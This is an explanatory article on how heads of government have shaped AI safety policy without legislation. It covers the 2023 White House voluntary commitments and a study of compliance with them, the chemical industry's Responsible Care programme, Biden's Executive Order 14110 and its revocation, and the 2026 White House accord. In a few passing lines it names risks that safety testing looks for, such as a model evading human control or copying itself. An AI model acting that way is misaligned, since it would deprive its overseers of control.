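# AI safety accords backed by heads of government, and AI policy made by executive announcement

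## What a head of government can do about AI without a new law

Since 2023 presidents and prime ministers have made much of the world's AI safety policy without passing laws. They have signed executive orders, persuaded companies to sign pledges, put their names to joint declarations at summits, and set policy in speeches and social media posts. The term executive announcement covers all of these: any public act by which a head of government, or their office, sets AI policy without a new law. The main examples run from July 2023, when seven companies made safety promises at the White House, to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general, not for some stronger future kind.)

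When a president signs a document on camera, it may be an order that federal agencies must obey or a document that no court would enforce, and the two look much the same. Trump called the 2026 accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which also reported that nobody can enforce the accord in law.

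Most of this policy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Governments want these models tested for safety because people could use them for cyberattacks, the models can pursue the wrong goal, and thieves could steal them. They have set up AI safety institutes to do some of the testing, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Developers can run tests too, but outsiders then have to trust their account of the results, and much of the detail is legitimately secret. This has led to interest in audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party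 with deep access to non-public information, who also measures the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Current practice falls far short of this. Outside assessors mostly work from public information, and developers that give them more access do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The best current work reaches the lowest, and the top two are not yet feasible. A politician's promise of "an independent audit" could therefore mean a great deal of scrutiny or very little.

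### The instruments

An executive order is a written directive from the US president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but the power is generally accepted. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). It binds agencies directly, but it reaches a private company only where a statute or contract already gives an agency authority over that company. Officials who ignore the order answer to the president, while a company that breaks a rule made under it faces whatever penalty the existing statute provides. Anyone the order harms can sue to stop agencies from carrying it out.

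Executive orders do not lapse when a president leaves office, but a successor can cancel them in a day. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice about union membership. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can refuse to fund an order that rests on delegated power, or nullify it, though it seldom manages to nullify one because the president can veto the bill. It can also codify an order or a company's promise by writing its content into statute, which no president can revoke alone.

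A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no statute requires and that carries no penalty of its own. Companies have reason to keep it because they care about their reputation and worry about what the government might do otherwise. It applies only to those who sign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the September 2026 meeting at the White House but did not sign the accord. Nobody can sue over a broken pledge as such, although US consumer-protection officials can sometimes treat one as deception. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and a new government can stop asking for such commitments.

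Governments make promises to one another in joint declarations. Unlike a treaty, a declaration needs no ratification, which in the United States would take two-thirds of the Senate. Drafters choose verbs that avoid firm commitments. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "affirm a shared vision" and "express our desire" to pursue an approach to AI. A declaration puts political pressure on the governments that sign it but places no duty on any AI company. A government that breaks its promises faces some embarrassment at the next summit, and a new government can abandon the declaration without a formal act.

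Speeches and posts are the weakest instrument a prime minister or president has for influencing companies, but a president can also use them to direct the executive branch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, had refused to drop its limits on military use of the model for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February 2026, Trump posted on his platform Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using the company's technology. That same day, the agency that runs much federal purchasing suspended all Anthropic models, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company.

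On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred agencies from enforcing the directive while the case went on. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no authority for the directive, and she did not rule that a president cannot give orders by post. Her ruling applied to the agencies because Trump was not a party. This fits what Richards writes about presidential directives in general, that the label matters little and each must rest on one of the president's powers.

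This example compares four ways of issuing the same rule, that an outside auditor must check a frontier model before release.

| The rule comes as | Where its force comes from | Whom it binds | What happens on a breach | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statute | A vote of the legislature | Every developer within its definitions | The penalties in the statute, through regulators and courts | The legislature, by passing another statute |
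| An executive order | The president's constitutional powers, or a power that Congress has delegated | Federal agencies; developers only through an existing statute or a federal contract | The agency withholds the contract or applies the older statute's penalty | The president or any successor, by a new order |
| A signed accord | Each company's own promise | The companies that signed | Bad publicity, perhaps a deception case | Any signatory, by withdrawing |
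| A summit declaration | The political word of governments | The governments that signed, and no developer | Diplomatic embarrassment | Any government, by ignoring it |

Courts can also strike down a statute or stop agencies from carrying out an order.

Trump's own measures in 2026 fall short of the rule in the table. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the order he signed in June calls for companies to voluntarily submit models for government review 30 days before release, whereas an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. An executive order can legally bind agencies without requiring anything of developers. In the accord, companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether their controls work, but they don't have to wait for the results before releasing a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds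 that the government appoints no common auditor and that the accord sets no single method of testing.

### The powers behind a promise

A company that signs a voluntary pledge usually knows what the government could do without a new law from Congress. Those existing powers explain why companies follow some pledges more closely than the wording suggests.

Purchasing is the most ordinary of these tools. An agency can write a safety requirement into a contract, and the supplier is then contractually bound to meet it. An analysis in the National Law Review in May 2026 listed federal procurement among the main channels through which AI rules were already taking hold outside Congress, with contract terms often spreading into the wider market. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits through contracts, most strictly for uses such as health and defence. Purchasing can also weaken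 safeguards. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use", which pushed suppliers to give up safeguards of their own.

Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. It told the court that the full set of sanctions, which included a ban on defence contractors doing business with it, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Courts set limits on how the government chooses its contractors. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its AI vendor but condemned using that choice to punish a company. In 1996 a federal appeals court threw out an executive order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

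The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further, because it can compel a company that does not want the contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it lets the president finance production of critical goods, set up voluntary agreements with industry, and require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them first when necessary for national defence. President Joe Biden used the act in his 2023 order on AI to make companies share safety test results. At a meeting in February 2026, Hegseth threatened both to blacklist Anthropic as a security risk and to use the act to make it provide Claude without its restrictions. It is doubtful that using the act this way would have worked. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt, said in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*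 (2026) that no government had ever used the act to compel a product its maker thought unsafe, or to dictate terms of service.

The act also expires unless Congress renews it. In August, most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but by mid-September the date had moved to December (Phillips 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Trump was then saying that existing laws already let him rein in dangerous AI. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act by five years but allow the compulsory contracts only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president worried about a new model would then have to declare an emergency before using those contracts.

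Export controls let the government require a licence before a company sends listed technology abroad. This is a serious threat to a developer with customers all over the world, and officials can act on it quickly. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* recounts that the government used these controls days after the voluntary order of June 2026, because of concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models. But the controls only govern who abroad may have a model, so they don't address the risks of its use at home.

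The Federal Trade Commission already applies consumer-protection law, after the fact, to companies' claims about their AI, including claims about safety. This gives companies some reason to keep their public promises, but also to make future promises vaguer.

A head of government can also threaten legislation. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the fact sheet for the July 2023 pledges, the White House also promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The signatories of the 2026 accord accept that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The strength of the threat depends on how likely a bill is to pass, and the National Law Review's analysis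 rated a comprehensive AI statute unlikely in the near term.

Companies may also want a federal law if it overrides state laws, which is called preemption, because they would then face one national rule instead of a different one in each state. A framework that the White House published in March 2026 proposes this, but it was still a proposal in the copy that AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) catalogued in July. An executive order normally cannot override state laws by itself, so a president needs Congress to pass a law or must persuade a court that existing federal law or the Constitution already overrides them.

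### Presidents and prime ministers

An American president does not control Congress. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which usually requires support from the other party, and Congress has preferred narrow measures on AI, such as the 2025 law against non-consensual AI-generated intimate images. Presidents therefore often make announcements in place of laws they cannot get passed. Announcements are also quick, and the president does not have to share the credit.

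A prime minister with a parliamentary majority is in nearly the opposite position. In Britain the government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, and a bill the cabinet really wants normally becomes law. But the prime minister has nothing quite like the executive order. Ministers can make binding regulations, but mostly under powers that existing Acts of Parliament give them. A prime minister therefore has different reasons for announcing policy instead of legislating. A bill takes up parliamentary time and fixes definitions in a field that changes monthly. The leading developers are mostly American, so a British statute would reach them only through what they do in Britain, and they might respond by holding products back. At a summit, a middle-sized country can try to shape rules that would apply beyond its own market.

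The lack of a statute means different things in presidential and parliamentary systems. When a president announces a policy and no law follows, Congress may well be the reason. If a prime minister with a secure majority announces policies for years without passing a law, the government more likely did not want one yet. But a president may also announce a mild policy to head off a law he would dislike.

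Three questions apply to any such initiative, and the answer to one does not settle the others. The first is what the text required and of whom, which usually depends on whether the verb is "shall" or "intend". The second is what officials and companies then did, which is harder to learn where companies decide what to publish. The third is how much still operates after the leader who announced it has left or changed course. Trump's post about Anthropic demanded a government-wide ban. Eight agencies issued orders to stop using the company's products, most of them within hours, and 27 days after the post an injunction stopped them from enforcing the ban.

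## The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments on AI safety at the White House. President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had called in the heads of four of these companies in May, and officials consulted 20 other governments while developing the commitments. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September. Apple signed in July 2024.

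The administration presented the promises as a stopgap, "an important bridge to government action". White House officials wrote in the full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), that minimising AI's risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the promises had no fixed end date and did not depend on who was president.

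The commitments were narrow in scope. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could release a model slightly weaker than the best one available without those clauses applying to it. Under this test, the promises would have required almost nothing of most of the September signatories, which were not at the frontier, so the White House changed the test for that group to models more powerful than the company's own best.

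### What outsiders could check

The commitments mention red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses. They also mention model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's permission.

| Promise | What an outsider could check | What an outsider could not check |
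|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, inside the company and with independent experts | Whether the company publishes results | How hard the testers tried |
| 2. Share information on risks with other companies and governments | Whether the company has joined a forum | What members tell one another there |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Very little, unless the company describes its security or a theft becomes public | Whether the defences work |
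| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | The published rules of the reward scheme | How the company handles the reports |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Whether the marks are there, by testing the product | Little of importance |
| 6. Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | Whether the reports exist and cover the listed topics | Whether the company left out bad results |
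| 7. Prioritise research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | Whether the company publishes such research | Whether it really has priority |
| 8. Use AI for society's greatest challenges, and educate workers and citizens | Whether projects exist | How much they achieve |

The sixth commitment was the only one in which companies promised to publish regular reports, which were also to describe their red-teaming. The text did not assign anyone to read the reports, set a deadline, or define how much testing or research would be enough.

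### The compliance study

The most thorough attempt to find out what the companies did is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the text's own wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. A company got a point only if its own published documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the paper used the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

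Two researchers scored every pair independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is decent but not impressive for yes-or-no questions. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague promises. For example, it is hard to say when a company has "protected children".

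The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had the least time because it signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had signed at least 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the promises.

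Scores for marking AI-generated content were high, at 92%, partly because many companies got points for having no audio or image models to mark. Salesforce got four of its 15 points this way, and without those four indicators its score would fall from 50% to 42%. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed for every risk on the list. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

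### One promise, step by step

For example, Wang and colleagues scored the third promise, on model weights, by turning it into three indicators and writing a criterion for each.

- The company keeps its weights in a secure environment. General cloud security does not count; the controls have to protect the weights themselves.
- The company runs a programme to detect insider threats that covers its models or AI services.
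- The company lets only staff whose job requires it reach the weights. Limits on access to code or data do not count.

Anthropic got the first point because it had described controls specifically meant to protect weights, including a rule that two people must approve certain actions. It got the second because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it handles dangerous capabilities, mentioned an insider-risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access without tying them to weights. This gave it a score of 67%, the same as OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon and Google got one point each. Meta got none, which is less surprising because it publishes the weights of its Llama models.

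The study gives two averages for this promise, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. They differ because the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default, since as far as they knew it did not develop frontier models. Those points raise the 16 companies' total from eight to 11 out of a possible 48, or from 17% to 23%. The lower figure better reflects what companies had shown, and it was the worst result for any of the eight promises.

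### How much the scores can tell

A company that scored zero may well have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. This matters most for weight security, where publishing details of the defences would help an attacker. But at least one company met each of the three criteria from public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed something safely.

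The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for steps towards a commitment even when their other actions undermined it. Meta got the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming and for rewarding people who report flaws. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had reported criticism of both. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the labs' safety work, said that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models. An OpenAI whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the model was safe. A rubric based on whether a test took place will miss that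 kind of problem.

The study also has no baseline from before July 2023, so it cannot show that the promises changed anything. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute said in FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* that the promises were broad and not "game-changing".

Later scorings have measured something slightly different. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety frameworks from 0 to 100%, with lower marks for "we may consider" than for a firm promise. That scale is finer than yes or no, but it still applies to documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public material. Only five of the nine answered the institute's survey,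 according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that no company scored above a C+ overall. Anthropic ranked first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four had signed the commitments in July 2023, with Google signing for DeepMind. Only xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received an F, and xAI is not known ever to have signed. Signing may have made the top four more careful, but it is at least as likely that companies that were already more careful chose to sign.

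### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have a much longer record of voluntary programmes, and the best-known test of one had discouraging results. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose codes of this kind only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or think inherently unsafe.

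The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to work on reducing waste, for instance, but did not specify by how much. Firms set their own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

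*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gives two competing predictions about firms that join a self-regulation programme. Members might improve faster than other firms, because laggards feel embarrassed in front of their peers, values spread and firms learn from one another. Or members might improve more slowly, because a firm can use the programme's good name to hide how little it does.

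They tested this on federal data to which factories must report their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. For each plant they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and added them up to get total emissions, E. Bigger plants emit more and some products are dirtier to make, so they also estimated what a plant of size s would normally emit in its own sector and year:

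E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A plant's relative emissions were the gap between E and E*, put on a common scale. A positive number meant the plant was dirtier than others of its size and type. King and Lenox averaged these numbers for each firm, measured how much the average improved from year to year, and compared members with non-members, controlling for the firm's size, starting emissions, focus on chemicals and public visibility.

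The firms that joined were already dirtier than their peers. After 1990 there was no sign that members improved faster, and in the comparisons between firms they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method that removes fixed differences between firms. But the stricter method is a weak test, because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that membership did not help, and it is less clear that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, or already made the easy cuts.

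The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over these years. The pace picked up after 1990 because of the non-members. The programme may have drawn attention to them. Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production for most of the industry's progress, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The programme did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that once it existed, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others. Companies can gain public trust from a voluntary programme without doing much of what they promised, which is a good reason to be wary of such programmes in general.

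Responsible Care later improved. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recounts that the industry responded to the study by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining firms that fell short. He and his colleagues then found that members were more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic chemicals. King is describing the influence of his own research, but the nuclear power industry fits the same pattern. Its self-regulating body was by most accounts a success, and it was backed by a federal regulator that could shut plants down.

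The companies that signed in 2023 faced no outside verification or sanctions, but the White House was promising an executive order and legislation. This made their situation closer to the nuclear case than to the chemical one, though only while the threat was credible. AI has no equivalent of the emissions register, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members and non-members with hard data.

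### Whether the promises spread

Most supporters did not claim that the commitments could replace law. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). The argument is that companies can make promises faster than legislators can pass laws, and that doing so gets companies used to a practice and lets legislators see a prototype first. If so, later texts should include the same commitments.

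Later agreements and policies drew on the July 2023 commitments. The code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in October 2023 repeats almost all of them. Biden's executive order of the same month "built on" them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies reaffirmed the eight promises nearly word for word and added a new one, to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories did not keep the new promise. The companies that signed the 2026 accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The 2023 commitments did not include this.

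Binding laws now include some of the same measures. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially and keep them secure, and a California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. It's hard to know how much the White House commitments influenced these laws. The European Parliament had already voted for rules on such models in June 2023, a month before the signing.

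The repetition of a promise in later documents is also weak evidence that companies are keeping it. Security for model weights appears in the G7 code, in guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and in an order on AI infrastructure that Biden signed in January 2025. Yet it was the promise on which companies scored worst, and most of those that made it publish nothing to show they are keeping it.

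Officials had learned something about drafting by 2024, when the White House obtained a second set of commitments, on sexual images made without consent. Wang and colleagues point out that these gave companies different duties according to what they do. Meta and Microsoft, for example, took on duties that reflected the platforms they run.

### After January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He could not revoke the commitments, because they were promises made by the companies, and by their own terms they are still in effect.

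After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements, and IBM used its statement to argue against mandatory outside audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article quoted nothing from the other seven.

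Around the start of March 2025, Anthropic removed the commitments from its website without notice. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credited the discovery to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and reported that the 2024 promises on sexual images stayed up. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour the deleted commitments.

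The companies now judge for themselves whether they are keeping their commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes both the 2023 commitments and the labs' own safety policies because the labs define safety, assess themselves against that definition, and revise it when they like, under pressure from competitors who may do less. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the unconditional promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). An earlier version of that policy had earned Anthropic its point for detecting insider threats.

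## Biden's executive order of October 2023 and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government, and it gave federal agencies about 150 tasks. The order had more legal force than the companies' promises but did not last as long. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, runs to 36 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons to civil rights. Most of it lists what agencies "shall" do, often within 90 to 270 days. Presidents traditionally do not direct independent regulators, and the order only "encouraged" them to act.

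### The duty to report

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which is best known for letting presidents compel contracts, but he relied on a part that lets the president require information from businesses in order to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department was already using this power to survey industries that matter to the military.

The order told the Commerce Secretary to start requiring reports within 90 days from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing that it meant to. The term covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. Each company had to report on:

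- its plans for training such models, and how it protected the training from attackers
- who held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of its red-team tests, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power to the government. Companies did not have to pass any test, and the reporting section gave Commerce no power to delay a model's release.

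A company knows how much computing power it will use before training starts, while nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. So the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger until Commerce came up with something better. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the line was 10²³, a thousand times lower. For clusters it was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster right on that line, running at its maximum, would reach the line for models in

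10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs well below the maximum, so a month is a better guess.

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent version (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would require any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months, to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, which is very little for firms of this size.

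The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty also covered plans, so it applied to developers before they had built a model above the threshold. By most estimates, the first such models, including xAI's Grok 3, came out in early 2025, after the order had been revoked.

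The legal argument for the reports was reasonable, but no court ruled on it before the revocation. Commerce said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could make the best models, whether the models were reliable, and how well they resisted tampering. It said the government also needed to prepare the defence industry for enemies who used such models. Critics objected to this use of what the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, called a Cold War-era law. The argument about military suppliers is fairly convincing. Using an industrial survey to find out whether a chatbot helps terrorists is harder to justify, though the act's wording on information is broad.

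It was also unclear what the government would do with the reports, as John Allison of the security firm Checkmarx pointed out to SC Media when the duty began. The act requires officials to keep such information confidential, so outsiders could not judge whether the reports had changed anything.

### The institute that the order did not create

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly develops measurements and voluntary standards, to write guidelines for testing AI. It does not mention the US AI Safety Institute, although people often credit the order with founding it. Vice President Harris announced the institute during a visit to Britain a few days after Biden signed the order, and Commerce housed it inside NIST.

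In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that, as the Department of Commerce described it, made the institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. The institute still had no basis in statute, and a president can withdraw a memorandum as easily as an order. It had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover the other frontier developers or provide for publishing the results.

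The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not abolish the U.S. AI Safety Institute, because the institute was based on the Commerce Secretary's control of the department and on agreements with companies.

### What agencies had done by late 2024

According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies had completed every action due in the first year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". After 270 days, the White House had also reported that agencies had met every deadline up to that point.

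Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and their colleagues tried to check such claims. They split the order into 150 requirements and counted a requirement as implemented only if they found public evidence other than White House fact sheets. This table combines results from Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) and *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*.

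| | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements due, and complete according to the White House | 21 | 69 |
| Confirmed as fully implemented | 11 (52%) | 49 (71%) |
| In progress, or only partly confirmed | 8 (38%) | 11 (16%) |
| No conclusive evidence | 2 (10%) | 9 (13%) |

Of the 150 requirements, including those not yet due, agencies had implemented 54 after 180 days, and another 25 were in progress. Stanford HAI last updated the tracker's results in June 2024, so the White House's figure for late 2024 has no comparable independent check.

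Some tasks that the researchers could not confirm may still have been completed. Homeland Security kept agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure secret, which is sensible because they might list weak points. The researchers were more critical of the Transportation Department, which had supposedly set up a new working group on AI. They found no evidence of the group outside the fact sheet.

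An agency could also complete a task without the policy taking effect. For example, the order required the Commerce Department to propose a rule making cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. Commerce completed the task by proposing the rule in January 2024. The rule was not final when Biden left office, so cloud companies never had to file a report under it.

Other work had more immediate effects. Agencies had hired more than 250 AI specialists. The White House budget office had issued two government-wide memos. M-24-10 required safeguards where an agency's AI could affect people's rights or safety, and M-24-18 covered buying AI. The Energy Department had tested models for risks to nuclear security, and a pilot programme had given more than 150 research teams computing power and other resources. The health department had finalised a rule on transparency for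 predictive algorithms in certified health software.

### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in a directive titled Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions. The Federal Register (2025) lists the AI order as item (ggg), between orders on COVID vaccination for federal workers and on sanctions in the West Bank. The directive's stated purposes concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and it mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order. Trump later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda, according to Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal the AI order.

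The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers, along with every task that agencies had not finished. The proposed reporting rule was still listed as not final in AGORA's copy of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), collected in November, and it no longer had an order supporting it. Actions that agencies had already completed stayed in place until someone reversed them.

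Three days later, Trump issued a replacement order (Federal Register, 2025). He told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might stand in the way of American "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind the actions they identified, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise the two memos, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan for AI.

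The qualification about applicable law protected final regulations, such as the one on health software. These regulations rest on statutes, and an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before repealing a final regulation, but not before withdrawing a proposed one.

The budget office replaced both memos in April 2025. The new versions put more weight on speed but kept the chief AI officers whom Biden's memo had introduced in each agency and still required safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI. Work inside agencies may therefore have changed less than one would expect from Trump's order.

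NIST's technical guidance was voluntary, so revoking the order ended no legal duty to follow it, and companies that had built their testing around the guidance could keep using it. The specialists kept their jobs unless an agency let them go, although some had come on short fellowships. California's 2025 law on frontier developers also used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Federal officials had put a computing threshold into a rule on exporting model weights, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains.

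The action plan, released in July 2025, called for less regulation but also for building an "AI evaluations ecosystem", according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. Support for testing powerful models was evidently not limited to Democrats.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The tasks listed in the statement were much less of a break with the institute's work. CAISI would stay in NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for dangerous abilities and help write voluntary standards.

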